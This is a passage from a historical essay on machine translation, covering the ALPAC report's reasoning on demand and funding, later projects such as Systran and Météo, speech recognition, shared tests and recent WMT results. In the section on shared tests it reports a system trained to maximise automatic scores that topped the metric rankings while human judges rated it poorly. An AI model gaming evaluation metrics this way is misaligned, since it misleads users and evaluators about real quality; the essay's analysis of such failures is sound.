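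The committee found two signs of unmet demand. Forty-five information offices, mostly governmental, had told a committee of the House of Representatives that a lack of translators limited their work. When ALPAC asked them again, 25 replied and nine clearly confirmed the problem, seven of them because they had no authorised posts for translators. The committee concluded that this was a problem for the agencies' budgets and had nothing to do with machine translation research. But offices that want translations and cannot afford translators are obvious customers for a cheaper method.

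The other sign was a programme that paid for translations in Israel, Poland and Yugoslavia with foreign currency from sales of surplus American crops. Demand was five times what the programme could supply. The committee dismissed this because "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable". Demand for free translations is a bad measure of need, since people will ask for things they hardly value, but it is evidence that demand grows as the price falls. Demand for raw output at $7.63 per 1,000 words would presumably have been somewhere between demand for free translations and demand at the usual price. The committee could have recommended a trial that offered users cheap translations at several prices and counted the orders, but it did not.

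There was also good evidence for caution. Referees for American journals, judging translated Soviet articles as if they were new submissions, would have accepted 31 percent from a physiology journal and 23 percent from a biophysics journal, but 76 percent of the cancer research. American chemists preferred translations of individual articles on request to translations of whole journals by two to one. The committee had also heard that intelligence agencies had too few analysts to use more translations, and it had met no intelligence organisation asking for more money for human translators. Cheaper translation would not have helped an analyst with no time to read it. Anyone who wants money for a new technology can claim that demand will appear later, so a sponsor is right to ask for some sign of it.

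### Demand outside the government

Hutchins's objection that the committee considered only the government's need for Russian documents is a little too strong, because the committee did put a figure on private translation. It used one agency owner's estimate of $7.5 million a year for commercial agencies, added about $2 million for companies' own translators, and arrived at a national total of $22 million, which may count some government payments to those agencies twice. But the committee's finding that there was no shortage covered only translation into English, so it left out manufacturers that needed their manuals in German or Japanese.

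*A Japanese View of Machine Translation* (1989), by the trade body Japan Electronic Industry Development Association (JEIDA), re-examined the committee's judgement two decades later. It put Japan's translation market in 1988 at about 800 billion yen, or roughly $6 billion. Documents for international trade dominated the market, and manuals and product catalogues alone made up about half of it. JEIDA concluded that if the American committee's report was a forecast, the committee had been wrong about the growth of demand. JEIDA also predicted that hidden demand would become actual demand once translation systems were in place.

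These numbers may be unreliable. JEIDA also printed an annual page count that, at the fees it reported, would make the market more than fifty times as large. It put the American government's spending on translation at $2.2 million, about a sixth of the committee's figure. Electronics companies also had machine translation systems to sell. The size of the Japanese market in 1988 mostly supports Hutchins's point about commerce, because customers were paying human translators' prices. It is weaker evidence that demand grows when translation gets cheaper, which JEIDA was still predicting.

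### The $20 million

ALPAC contrasted this small business with the $20 million that the government had spent on research (exactly $19,806,696 in its list). In his draft of May 1965, Pierce had written $15 million, close to one year's government spending on translation. The published figure was more than a year's spending.

Hutchins takes several items out of the total:

- $59,000 for ALPAC itself
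- $35,033 for three conferences
- $101,250 for a research unit in Cambridge, England
- $1,362,200 for Zellig Harris's linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania, which even at the time people did not regard as directly related to machine translation

Together these come to about $1.6 million and leave $18.2 million. To reach his estimate of $12 to 13 million, Hutchins has to assume that more than half of the Air Force's $9.6 million went on developing computer equipment. Based on evidence from outside the report, he thinks the share may have been as high as two-thirds. The committee's list gives only yearly totals for the Air Force, so it can't be used to check this. Hutchins agrees with the committee that the return on the money was poor.

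Success would have been worth a good deal even on the committee's narrow measure of need, so the dispute matters less than it seems. A machine that produced English as good as the Joint Publications Research Service's for $7.63 per 1,000 Russian words would have cut the cost by 65 percent. In the Air Force's own translation office, where layout and proofreading made up much of the bill, the cut would have been about 38 percent. On $13 million a year, these cuts would have saved roughly $5 million to $8 million, enough to repay $20 million in about four years or less. An agency could have justified the research on these figures if it expected success within ten years, but not if it thought success unlikely or several decades away. The committee had little evidence of whether or when success would come beyond Yngve's letter and the state of the programs in 1965.

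## Machine translation funding after 1966

Sponsors of machine translation research withdrew at different times, one of them before the ALPAC committee had met, and the Air Force was still funding such research in the 1970s. Yet Winfred Lehmann and Jonathan Slocum, successive directors of the machine translation project at the University of Texas, both blame ALPAC's report for ending nearly all work of this kind (Lehmann and Slocum 1998, *Machine Translation at Texas*). Lehmann calls the report shameful.

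### Spending up to 1965

The National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research*, an appendix to the ALPAC report, lists funding by ALPAC's sponsors. The armed services reported totals for each fiscal year, while the NSF and the CIA listed individual grants. The table sorts those grants into the same fiscal years, which then ran from July to June, and gives amounts in thousands of dollars.

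| Fiscal year | Air Force | Army and Navy | CIA | NSF | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 927 | 275 | 439 | 700 | 2,341 |
| 1962 | 561 | 185 | 438 | 1,060 | 2,244 |
| 1963 | 600 | 305 | 250 | 1,212 | 2,367 |
| 1964 | 2,045 | 380 | 0 | 1,707 | 4,132 |
| 1965 | 680 | 325 | 0 | 538 | 1,543 |

On these figures, spending fell by almost two-thirds in the year before ALPAC published its report. Part of that fall is probably due to missing awards, because the list stops on 11 June 1965 and the NSF had dated its grant to Harvard in the last week of June in each of the three previous years. Military spending did drop by more than half, but only to about its 1963 level.

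Before 1966, funding trends differed by sponsor. The Air Force cut its machine translation budget by more than 60 percent between 1959, when it spent $1.5 million, and 1962. The CIA stopped funding Georgetown's project in March 1963. The NSF increased its grants every year from 1960 to 1964.

### Which projects ended, and when

The list ends in 1965, so the later history has to be traced through individual projects. According to Hutchins, the universities of Washington and Michigan ended their projects in 1962, Georgetown had no funding after 1963, and Harvard ended its project in 1964. *Machine Translation in North America* reports that the National Bureau of Standards closed its project in 1963, IBM in 1966 and the Bunker-Ramo Corporation in 1967.

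The research did not end as neatly as these dates suggest. *Automatic Translation of Languages Since 1960* (Josselson, 1971) reported that Georgetown had resumed the research in 1965 under a new director. Harvard's group had moved on to mathematical models of language, and the RAND Corporation's had turned to theoretical linguistics in about 1963. One source gives 1964 as the end of the work at the University of California at Berkeley, but a project there on Chinese–English translation ran from 1967 to 1975 and built a dictionary of about 80,000 entries.

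Harry Josselson's project at Wayne State University lasted until 1972 with support from the Office of Naval Research. The Texas project kept its government funding until about 1975. From 1972 to 1974, the Air Force also paid for a study of the role of meaning in machine translation.

The usual claim that the 1966 report ended American funding for twenty years is about right for the NSF but wrong for the government as a whole. Lehmann writes in *Machine Translation Resurrected* that some support continued, but that the NSF paid no further attention to the subject until it co-sponsored a conference in 1985. The military agencies kept funding the research for most of a decade. The leanest period for American research was probably from 1975 to 1985. At the end of it, Slocum (1985) wrote that there was no government funding in the United States, while Japan and Europe were subsidising the work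 heavily. Hutchins gives the figure of twenty years but says in the same article that the report's impact can be exaggerated.

The Texas project lost its programmers and most of its linguists during a gap in funding. The German company Siemens, whose translators could not keep up with demand, took over the funding in late 1978. When Slocum arrived in January 1979, a single run of the existing program took several hours on a very large computer with parts of its operating system removed. He wrote a new program, and the project delivered a working version to Siemens in 1984. Siemens planned from the start for human translators to correct the output, because it had human translations corrected too.

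### The Air Force keeps a translation program

Peter Toma, a Hungarian-born programmer whose work ALPAC had judged, developed the most widely used translation program of the next two decades. He had worked at Georgetown and then written translation programs for a company in Los Angeles. In *My First 30 Years with MT* (1997), Toma complains that the committee secretly obtained samples of his output while he was abroad.

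Toma's new program was called Systran. The German Science Foundation gave him a grant after ten linguists and ten computer specialists had assessed his plans in May 1965. At the end of that year he applied to the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force research office in New York State, which also funded him. Pigott (1993), in *Systran Development at the EC Commission 1976 to 1992*, writes instead that ALPAC stopped all American funding and German money saved the project. Toma was in a better position to know who paid him, and *Optimization of SYSTRAN System*, a technical report by Toma, Kozilik and Perwin, supports his account of a continuing American role. It describes work for the Rome centre under a contract that began in October 1970.

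In January 1969 the Air Force installed Systran at its Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, replacing IBM's Mark II, the program whose output ALPAC had printed. Toma says Systran was ten times faster and much better. He was selling it, but the Air Force renewed his contracts every year from 1970 to 1973, and Toma (1976) wrote that it depended on the program more each year. NASA paid for an English–Russian version for the joint Apollo–Soyuz mission.

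A 1965 Air Force evaluation, which Josselson describes, found that the division's post-edited Mark II translations were comparable to standard human ones, were competitive in cost, and often took less than half the time. ALPAC reported that machine translation took the division 109 days, while outside translators took at least 65. Both findings could be true if documents spent most of their time waiting between steps, and Pierce had blamed such queues in his draft.

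Other readers accepted lower-quality translations. Georgetown's program lost its funding but stayed in use at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and at a European atomic research centre in Italy. Oak Ridge could deliver a machine translation in a week, or overnight if necessary, while an outside agency took four to six weeks. The laboratory had not tested the quality rigorously, but it had asked many users, and almost all gave favourable opinions. Josselson received these opinions from the group that ran the service, so they are weaker evidence than the reading tests of the 1960s, although they agree with those tests.

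Friedrich Krollmann, who ran the Mannheim glossary service that ALPAC had praised, argued in his reply to the report that machine and human translation should not be judged by each other's standards. In his view, machine translation could convey the essential information in a text, while human translation could supply a full version.

### The European Commission

By the end of 1975 the European Commission had signed a contract with Toma's company to develop Systran for English and French. According to Pigott, a translator who worked on the program from the first day, the Commission chose Systran because it was the only program in operation that could translate full texts between any two of the Community's languages, and because it would run on the Commission's IBM computer without changes. The contract gave the Commission the right to use the program and ownership of the dictionaries it developed,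 but not ownership of the program.

Early quality was poor. One of the first translated sentences had *sur l'autre main* for "on the other hand", using the French word for the body part. The Commission assigned six translators to improve the dictionaries, but after two months all except Pigott returned to ordinary translation because they saw little future in the work. An outside evaluation at the end of 1976 was fairly positive, and evaluations in 1978 and 1979 found substantial progress.

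The program still took more than ten years to come into general use. By May 1993 the Commission's staff were using it for almost 1,500 texts a month, averaging six pages each. Pigott says they wanted rapid, medium-quality translation. An American agency that had bought the program in 1976 and asked for a return within five years would have had good reason to cancel it.

### Canada's weather bulletins

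Canada began paying for machine translation research at about the time ALPAC was advising against it. From 1966 the National Research Council of Canada funded a group at the University of Montreal, and in 1973 the government's Translation Bureau took over the funding. The bureau's need for translation was growing because Canada had made English and French its official languages. Macklovitch (1984) gives the bureau's workload as 73 million words in 1968–69 and 276 million in 1981–82.

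The group's one great success was a narrow system for translating weather forecasts, a task a translator had suggested because forecasts were so repetitive. The bureau ordered the system in May 1975, and it went into regular service on 25 May 1977 under the name Météo. *The METEO System* (Thouin, 1982) describes a program that looked up each word in a dictionary for weather reports and tried to fit each sentence into one of a few standard patterns, such as a weather condition, a change and another condition. If a word was missing from the dictionary or a sentence was ambiguous, the program sent the sentence untranslated to a human translator.

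Météo processed about 11,000 of the bureau's 18,000 daily words of weather text and translated about 80 percent of those without help, or about half the total. The computing cost three or four Canadian cents a word, a fraction of the price of human translation. The human translators did not correct the other sentences, although Thouin thought they should be able to. They were also happier in the job. Before Météo, few had stayed for more than six months, but by 1982 all but one had been there for at least two or three years.

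Isabelle (1985) called Météo the only system then producing high-quality translation, despite its very narrow scope. Nobody edited the sentences Météo translated, so they met ALPAC's strict definition of machine translation. ALPAC had denied only that such translation existed for general scientific text. The committee had seen good output from simple or selected text, but Pierce's draft dismissed it as having "no practical significance", which was wrong for a customer with millions of words of similar text to translate every year.

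### Japan's answer to ALPAC

In 1982 the Japanese government started the Mu project, a four-year national machine translation programme, and followed it with a second project aimed at practical use. By 1989, JEIDA listed fifteen companies developing their own systems, including Fujitsu, Toshiba and Hitachi. Manufacturers had sold more than 4,000 systems, although JEIDA had heard that customers had returned many of them and left others idle. Users also complained that the systems fell far short of the sales talk.

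According to JEIDA, raw English–Japanese machine output cost 180 yen a page, against 2,550 yen for human translation. Once a service had added the client's technical terms and corrected the output, the price rose to 2,100 yen, so the customer saved only 18 percent. For Japanese–English translation the saving was 25 percent. Post-editing therefore removed most of the savings, as ALPAC would have expected. Some customers still bought raw output to get the gist of a document, and went back to the source when accuracy mattered.

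JEIDA thought that ALPAC had also misjudged the technology's progress, and the practical systems on three continents support this view. But in JEIDA's own tests, only some sentences came out well. Others came out wrong or not at all, and some were strings of fragments from which a specialist could guess the content. ALPAC was right that no machine would soon replace human translators, but it assumed too quickly that less capable systems would find no customers.

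### The money for computational linguistics

Pierce had asked for $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics. Slocum writes that agencies instead reduced or eliminated funding for language processing in general. Researchers in the field blamed the translation projects and shunned the people who worked on them. When Slocum gave his first paper on machine translation in 1980, a married couple spent the whole question period screaming at him. Slocum learned about the cuts long after they happened and gives no budget figures, so his account doesn't show how much money was lost.

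In March 1976 David Hays, a former member of ALPAC, helped run a government seminar on translation by computer. In the proceedings, *FBIS Seminar on Machine Translation* (Hays and Mathias, 1976), the Berkeley linguist Wallace Chafe says that computers had been unfashionable in linguistics, except in phonetics, and that the subject had fallen behind in handling large amounts of data. ALPAC had wanted linguists to use computers for this purpose. Chafe blamed the profession's attitudes, so lack of money may not be the only reason the subject fell behind.

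ALPAC's advice to build practical aids for translators had led to little progress either. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which hosted the seminar, was translating nearly 100 million words a year, all with human translators. Its representative told the audience that another agency in Washington had six filing cabinets of foreign documents it lacked the capacity to translate.

Agencies could easily follow only the negative part of the advice. An official can stop funding a subject just by letting its grants run out, but to start funding one, somebody has to find the money, take responsibility for it and defend it against other claims. Pierce gave his figure in a separate statement to the Academy's president, not in ALPAC's recommendations, and nobody had ranked it against the NSF's other programmes.

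Machine translation and linguistics also shared a budget. The NSF's list of translation grants for fiscal 1964 included $414,000 for Zellig Harris's linguistics research at the University of Pennsylvania, about a quarter of the total. If officials closed the translation budget without creating another, work like Harris's would lose its funding too. A committee that wants one line of research to continue after another ends should therefore name a sum, an office and a starting date in its recommendation.

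### How much of the decline ALPAC caused

Disappointment with machine translation preceded the report and helped prompt it. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach. Companies had promised quick, clean translations, and the Itek Corporation had opened a translation service in New York that closed within a few months. Josselson thought these exaggerated claims and the amount spent led the NSF's director to ask for a review. Disappointment is also a good explanation for the cuts the Air Force and the CIA made before 1964.

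In late 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct and apparent relationship to a military function. The amendment came too late to explain any closure in the 1960s. It might have contributed to the end of the Navy's support for Wayne State in 1972 and the Air Force's for Texas in about 1975, but this is a guess, since Lehmann and Slocum do not mention it when they describe how the Texas funding ended. It would have threatened Systran much less, because the Air Force used the program every day.

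The NSF's funding record is the best evidence that the report mattered. Its machine translation grants had grown for four years in a row, and it had asked for the review, but afterward it funded no machine translation research for nearly two decades. Earlier disappointment with the field doesn't explain that change, and neither does a rule for the Defense Department. General pressure on science budgets might explain part of it, but not a complete halt.

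Evidence from other countries supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Canada, France and Japan kept working on machine translation, but they also needed it more than the United States did. Most of the world's scientists already published in English, whereas Canada's government had to issue its documents in two languages. A Soviet journal remarked at the time that the committee's findings might suit American conditions but did not apply to the Soviet Union.

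In the United States, funding depended largely on whether an official with a budget accepted the report. Zbigniew Pankowicz of the Rome centre rejected it. He wrote a memorandum, in his own name, that accused the committee of using obsolete figures, concealing favourable data and omitting some witnesses' dissenting views. He also found money for the Texas project and for another translation system, Logos, and Lehmann credited him with keeping the technology from vanishing. His centre also sponsored Toma. Researchers who had depended on the NSF had no comparable supporter.

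## Speech recognition and the return of translation research through shared tests

Three years after the ALPAC report, Pierce made a similar case against speech recognition, in which a computer turns spoken words into text or commands. He gave his own opinion in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, "Whither Speech Recognition?" (1969), without a committee, witnesses or commissioned experiments. His employer, Bell Telephone Laboratories, was working on the problem, so he could also act on his opinion.

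### Pierce's letter and its effect

Pierce argued that people understand speech largely by guessing. In one of his examples, retold by Furui (2015), native English speakers on a noisy train can follow a conversation that fluent foreigners cannot, because they have a better idea of what people are likely to say. Pierce concluded that a machine able to type whatever anyone said would need roughly a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. That left narrower uses, such as spoken commands. He accepted that programs could recognise a small vocabulary from a few speakers about 95 percent of the time, but he saw no economically sound use for such programs.

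Pierce also attacked the researchers. He wrote that glamorous subjects had attracted easy money since Sputnik, and that "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor." In Furui's summary, Pierce complained that the field had produced no firm knowledge because its researchers were having experiences instead of running experiments.

Some computer scientists who disputed the letter conceded that results were often obscure and that their young field had not settled what made a good experiment. But they pointed out that most people talk four to ten times as fast as they type, and argued that a program taking commands could determine as well as any human listener which commands made sense at that moment. They estimated that programs could already recognise 100 words in real time with 95 percent accuracy. They did not think this was good enough, but expected useful results in limited settings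 after a few years' work on computers ten times as fast.

According to Furui, the letter stopped speech recognition research at Bell Labs. Fumitada Itakura restarted it some years later while on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT, which had taken up speech recognition as basic research in the late 1960s. *Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review* (2010) describes Itakura's contribution, a way to compare speech sounds using linear predictive coding, which engineers already used to transmit speech efficiently. Bell Labs therefore resumed this research partly because a laboratory abroad had not followed Pierce's advice.

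Pierce was right that general recognition was a long way off. Furui recalls telling an audience, after twenty years in the field, that human-level performance would take another twenty. Twenty-five years later it still had not come. But Pierce was too pessimistic about limited uses. *A Perspective on Speech Recognition* (1990), a Bell Labs article, dates the first useful applications to the late 1970s. By 1990 customers could buy equipment that recognised digits spoken by anyone over the telephone, or several thousand words spoken one at a time by a speaker it had been set up for.

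### The speech programme of 1971 to 1976

The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) took the opposite view from Pierce. In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, proposed a five-year research effort with targets set in advance. By 1976 a computer program was to understand connected speech, without pauses between words, from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room. The sentences would follow an artificial grammar and use a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and the program had to get the meaning wrong less than 10 percent of the time. It could take a few times as long as the speech itself, on a computer executing 100 million instructions a second, far faster than the researchers' own machines.

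In September 1976 the contractors demonstrated four programs: Harpy and Hearsay-II from Carnegie Mellon University, HWIM ("Hear What I Mean") from Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), and one from the System Development Corporation (SDC). Dennis Klatt of MIT collected the results in his 1977 review of the project. The table also gives the average number of words that could come next at each point in a sentence, since a program with fewer words to choose from has an easier task.

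| Program | Possible next words, on average | Sentences understood |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 33 | 95% |
| Hearsay-II | 33 | 91% |
| Hearsay-II, looser grammar | 46 | 74% |
| HWIM | nearly 200 | 44% |
| SDC's program | about 100 | 24% |

Harpy met the targets, with 1,011 words and a 5 percent error rate, and ran about ten times faster than the planners had expected. Its developers had compared two earlier Carnegie Mellon programs, Hearsay-I, which stored its knowledge as procedures, and Dragon, which stored it as a network of states with a probability for each step between them. *The Harpy speech recognition system*, the thesis on the program, describes the result as a network without the probabilities. The network contained every sentence the program could accept, and Harpy searched it by following only the few most promising paths at once. Later systems kept this search method and restored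 the probabilities.

ARPA did not fund the follow-on that the researchers wanted. The table shows one good reason. The targets specified the size of the vocabulary but not the sentences, so each group tested its program on its own task. Harpy's users asked for documents, while HWIM's asked about travel budgets, with questions such as "What is the round-trip fare to Chicago?" Nobody could tell whether HWIM's 44 percent on the harder task was a better result than Harpy's 95 percent on the easier one. Hearsay-II's score fell by 17 points when the choice at each point grew from 33 words to 46, which suggests that Harpy's would have fallen too. Harpy's method was also hard to extend, because nobody can write out in advance a network of everything people might say. The contractors did not consider the programs ready for use, and ARPA's leaders were by then asking for research with clear military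 applications.

A funder that sets numerical targets can see them met and still not know what to do next. ARPA, for example, had learned only that one program could reach 95 percent accuracy under conditions its own developers had chosen.

### How a shared test works

In the mid-1980s the agency resumed funding on a different basis. KubeDojo's online history *The DARPA SUR Program* credits programme manager Charles Wayne with rebuilding American funding for speech and language research around shared tests, in which competing groups run their systems on the same unseen data and are scored in the same way. The agency's Resource Management task had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, like the 1971 targets, but this time every group worked on the same sentences.

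The test's organisers start by giving all entrants the same training data, or at least a list of recommended data. Otherwise a group with better recordings could beat a group with better methods. For its 2026 test of general translation, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT, 2026) published a collection of training texts. It also ran a separate contest for models below a size limit, which developers had to release publicly.

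The test data stay hidden until everyone has finished building their systems. WMT released its texts on 18 June 2026 and closed submissions on 2 July, giving entrants two weeks to run their systems. Hiding the data prevents developers from tuning a program to the test sentences, which the organisers of the 1954 translation demonstration could do because they had selected the sentences themselves. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version, in which entrants submit a complete working system and the organisers run it.

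A neutral body then scores every entry by the same rule. In speech recognition the usual score is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the speaker said. If someone says "list all trips to California this year" and the program prints "list trips to California this here", it has dropped one word and got another wrong, so its error rate is two out of seven, or 29 percent.

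Finally, the organisers repeat the test regularly and make it harder when scores get too high. *Statistical Modeling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)* (2013) describes how a series of tasks set by DARPA and the National Security Agency drove much of the field's development. The tasks progressed from the 1,000-word task to unrestricted dictation in the mid-1990s, and then to news broadcasts and telephone conversations.

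This procedure answered Pierce's complaints. A polished demonstration doesn't raise a score on a shared test, so glamour helps little and deceit is much harder. Each entry is an experiment in his sense, because other groups can see which change in method went with which change in score. A manager can compare rivals without understanding their methods, stop paying for an approach that keeps losing, and show superiors a falling error rate when they ask what the money has achieved. ALPAC's sponsors had no such procedure. Carroll's rating experiment compared three programs once, on one book, and nobody repeated it.

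### What shared tests discourage

When researchers are judged by their scores in each round of tests, they have reason to make small improvements to the current best method rather than try a new one that would do worse at first. Furui's history of speech recognition fits this pattern. Researchers refined the statistical framework of the 1980s, which remained the basis of the field until about 2010, and neural networks then greatly improved performance within a few years. The tests gave researchers no reason to switch sooner, but they may have delayed the change only a little, because neural networks needed more computing power and data before they could outperform the older methods.

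Shared tests also changed who did the work. Fred Jelinek, who led IBM's speech group, supposedly said, "Every time I fire a linguist, the performance of the speech recognizer goes up." *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017) repeats the remark. It is a joke, but test scores do not measure how well researchers explain language. ALPAC had wanted agencies to fund research into how language works for its own sake.

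The most serious danger is that developers optimise for the score and lose sight of what it was supposed to measure. Translation is more exposed to this than speech recognition, because a sentence has many good translations and errors can't simply be counted. WMT ranks its entries with automatic scores and then has people judge most of the better ones. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. Its developers had rewarded it during training for high automatic scores of the same kind. Human judges placed it well below the top in several languages. It had the best automatic score for English to Egyptian Arabic, but the judges gave it 3.2 points out of 100, against 78.5 for a human translation. Many systems wrote formal Arabic instead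 of Egyptian, and the automatic scores could easily miss this because most of them do not check which language a translation is in.

Even an honest score may be valid only for the kinds of text its designers used. Most automatic translation scores were developed on WMT's own tests. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues collected 18,800 human annotations of translation errors to check such scores on other kinds of text, and found that people often disagreed with the scores. In response to these problems, WMT planned for 2026 to have people judge every entry except obviously broken ones, and to publish no early ranking from automatic scores.

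### Learning translation from paired texts

The method that revived machine translation came from speech recognition. Jelinek's team at IBM had treated recognition as a probability problem since the 1970s. Its programs estimated from recordings how likely each word was to produce a given sound, and from large amounts of text how likely each word was to follow the ones before it. Around 1990 Peter Brown and others in the group applied the same reasoning to translation, using the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which the government published in English and French.

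The main difficulty is that paired texts show which sentences match but not which words. A program can work out the word matches by counting. Suppose it has only two pairs, "the house" with *la maison* and "the flower" with *la fleur*. It starts by giving each English word an equal chance, one in three, of producing each of the three French words. *Maison* is then equally likely to have come from "the" or "house", so the program credits half a count to each, and it treats the other French words the same way. "The" collects one count for *la*, half from each pair, and half a count each for *maison* and *fleur*. Dividing by the total of two gives new probabilities of 0.50 for *la* and 0.25 each for *maison* and *fleur*. "House" occurs in only one pair and ends up with 0.50 each for *la* and *maison*.

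The program then repeats the calculation with these new probabilities. *Maison* is now twice as likely to have come from "house" (0.50) as from "the" (0.25), so "house" receives two-thirds of the count and "the" one-third. This slightly strengthens the link between "the" and *la*, which in turn strengthens the link between "house" and *maison*.

| Round | Probability that "the" gives *la* | Probability that "house" gives *maison* |
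|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

After ten rounds the program has built a usable dictionary itself. With hundreds of thousands of sentences, the same procedure produces probabilities for thousands of words. It also reproduces the peculiarities of its data. For example, IBM's program learned to translate "hear" almost always as *bravo*, because members of the Canadian parliament shout "Hear, hear!"

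To translate a French sentence, the IBM program searched for the English sentence with the highest product of two probabilities. The first was the probability that the English sentence would be translated into the French one, which the program estimated from the paired texts. The second was the probability that someone would write the English sentence, which it estimated by counting short sequences of words in English text. The second probability helps with ambiguous words. A program that has counted phrases in English scientific writing will choose "cells of different tissues" over the Air Force program's "cages of different fabrics" because the first phrase is far more common, and it needs no knowledge of biology to do so.

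In their 1990 paper, Brown and his colleagues tested IBM's program on 73 French sentences using a vocabulary of 1,000 common words, and about half the translations were acceptable. Systran, which relied on dictionaries and hand-written rules, had been in daily use for two decades. In DARPA's tests of the early 1990s, a later version of IBM's program produced more fluent English than Systran but conveyed less of the meaning. A reviewer in 1990 who considered only the current quality of the translations would have had good reason to reject IBM's approach.

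In 1988, a referee reviewing the first conference paper on translation by Jelinek's group at IBM wrote that the field had recognised statistical translation as a mistake by 1950, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." The conference accepted the paper anyway, and Jelinek later showed the report to an audience. The referee was partly right about the history, since the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested statistical methods in 1949 and researchers had given them up. But Weaver's contemporaries had slow computers and almost no machine-readable text. By 1988 both conditions had changed, and IBM could pay for the work itself without asking a sceptical agency.

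### Neural networks and language models

Statistical systems improved for about twenty years as researchers moved from single words to phrases and collected more text. In 2016, Google began replacing its phrase-based service with neural networks. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers instead of storing translations in a table. It calculates the next word of the translation from the whole source sentence and the words it has already produced. Training adjusts millions of the network's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word the human translator used. Because the calculation includes the whole sentence, the network can use a distant word to determine whether *luk* means an onion or a bow.

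Today's large language models extend the same idea. Developers train them to predict the next word in enormous collections of text in many languages, most of it without paired translations. The models learn to translate, among other skills, and developers then refine them with translated examples. Most of the 36 entries submitted to WMT in 2025 used such models.

Some of the engineering has since moved into plain-language instructions. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that asks a model for a translation, asks it to translate again "to make it better", and uses another instruction to choose between two versions. Hand-written rules are still used. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists a system for Northern Sámi and English that combines existing dictionaries and rules, a sensible choice for a language with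 few speakers and little paired text.

### Machine translation in 2025 and 2026

In WMT's 2025 test, people judged systems on 16 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of them, and in 10 of those 14 it equalled or beat the human translation. Human translations were in the top group for only 6 of the 15 pairs that had one. Kocmi and colleagues warn that the judges' tastes may account for some of this, and that WMT's professional translators did not revise their work as thoroughly as translators of legal documents or published books would. Gemini outscored the human translation from English to Russian, 83.4 to 70.5, but trailed it from English to Icelandic, 77.6 to 87.5.

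Rarer languages remain difficult to translate. For Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, the best system scored 9.8 out of 100, and many systems wrote Swahili instead. But the human translation scored only 9.6, and the judges hardly agreed with one another, so the low scores may reflect the judging as much as the systems.

By late 2026, newer models had increased their lead over conventional translation services. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, scored many systems on 20 of WMT's 2026 language pairs with two automatic methods that use other AI models as judges.

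| System | Detailed checklist, two AI judges | General rating, one AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.3 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Hy-MT3 (Tencent's own, much smaller) | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Microsoft Translator | 66.5 | 67.0 |

DeepSeek's model and an older Qwen model produced the checklist scores, and the two top-scoring systems were related to these judges. An OpenAI model gave the general rating and ranked the same two systems highest by a smaller margin, which suggests that bias towards related models does not explain the whole lead. The gap between the language models and the conventional service is too large for this bias to matter.

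Models with high average scores still make errors that users notice. Tencent's team examined 5,000 samples of real-world text and found that its previous model made at least one accuracy error in 56 percent of them, and left something out or added something in 21 percent. The new model cut the share with omissions or additions by 74 percent, to between 5 and 6 percent.

Standard tests are therefore becoming less useful for comparing good systems. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) responded in *Last Translation Benchmark* by asking 307 contributors to write texts that current systems get wrong. Each of the 3,456 examples has specific rules for a correct translation, and the organisers accepted an example only if at least eight of ten systems failed it. In one English example, two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record, yet Google Translate and two leading language models all used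 the Czech word for female nurses.

On the benchmark's evaluation set, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 40 percent of the examples, GPT-5.6 Sol about a third and Google Translate about 2 percent. The human translations passed nearly all of them because contributors had to supply one that passed. Other bilingual people, who rated a sample without seeing the rules, gave the human translations 81 points and Gemini's 77, a much smaller difference. The benchmark shows where the models of mid-2026 failed but doesn't measure how often they fail on ordinary text. Stronger models released since then would probably do better.

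Speech recognition has followed the same course. In 2016 Microsoft reported a system that made about as many errors as professional transcribers, roughly 6 percent of words, on a standard set of telephone conversations. WMT now uses an automatic recogniser to transcribe the online videos in its tests. Speech was still the hardest category to translate in 2025, probably because of errors in those transcripts. Part of the gap also comes from the test's design, because the organisers chose the hardest speech clips but had too few literary texts to do the same.

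### What Pierce foresaw

Pierce was right in 1966 that language research had to be done on a large scale. Robert Mercer of the IBM group expressed the same view in a phrase that speech researchers still quote, "There is no data like more data". Each later advance in translation used more text than the one before.

Pierce expected linguists to study large collections of text in order to write better grammar rules. He did not foresee that the text could replace hand-written rules. IBM's program had no rules of French grammar, and it could still improve whenever the group gave it more sentences. This also weakens his 1969 argument that a machine would need a native speaker's knowledge before it could recognise ordinary speech. Counts of which words follow which supplied enough of that knowledge for dictation, long before any program could hold a general conversation.

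His point about guessing has lasted better. When Zouhar and colleagues gave language models the rules for each difficult example before translation, the average pass rate rose from 7 to 90 percent. The models could nearly always translate the sentence correctly once the difficulty was explained, but they lacked a human reader's sense that something in it needed attention.

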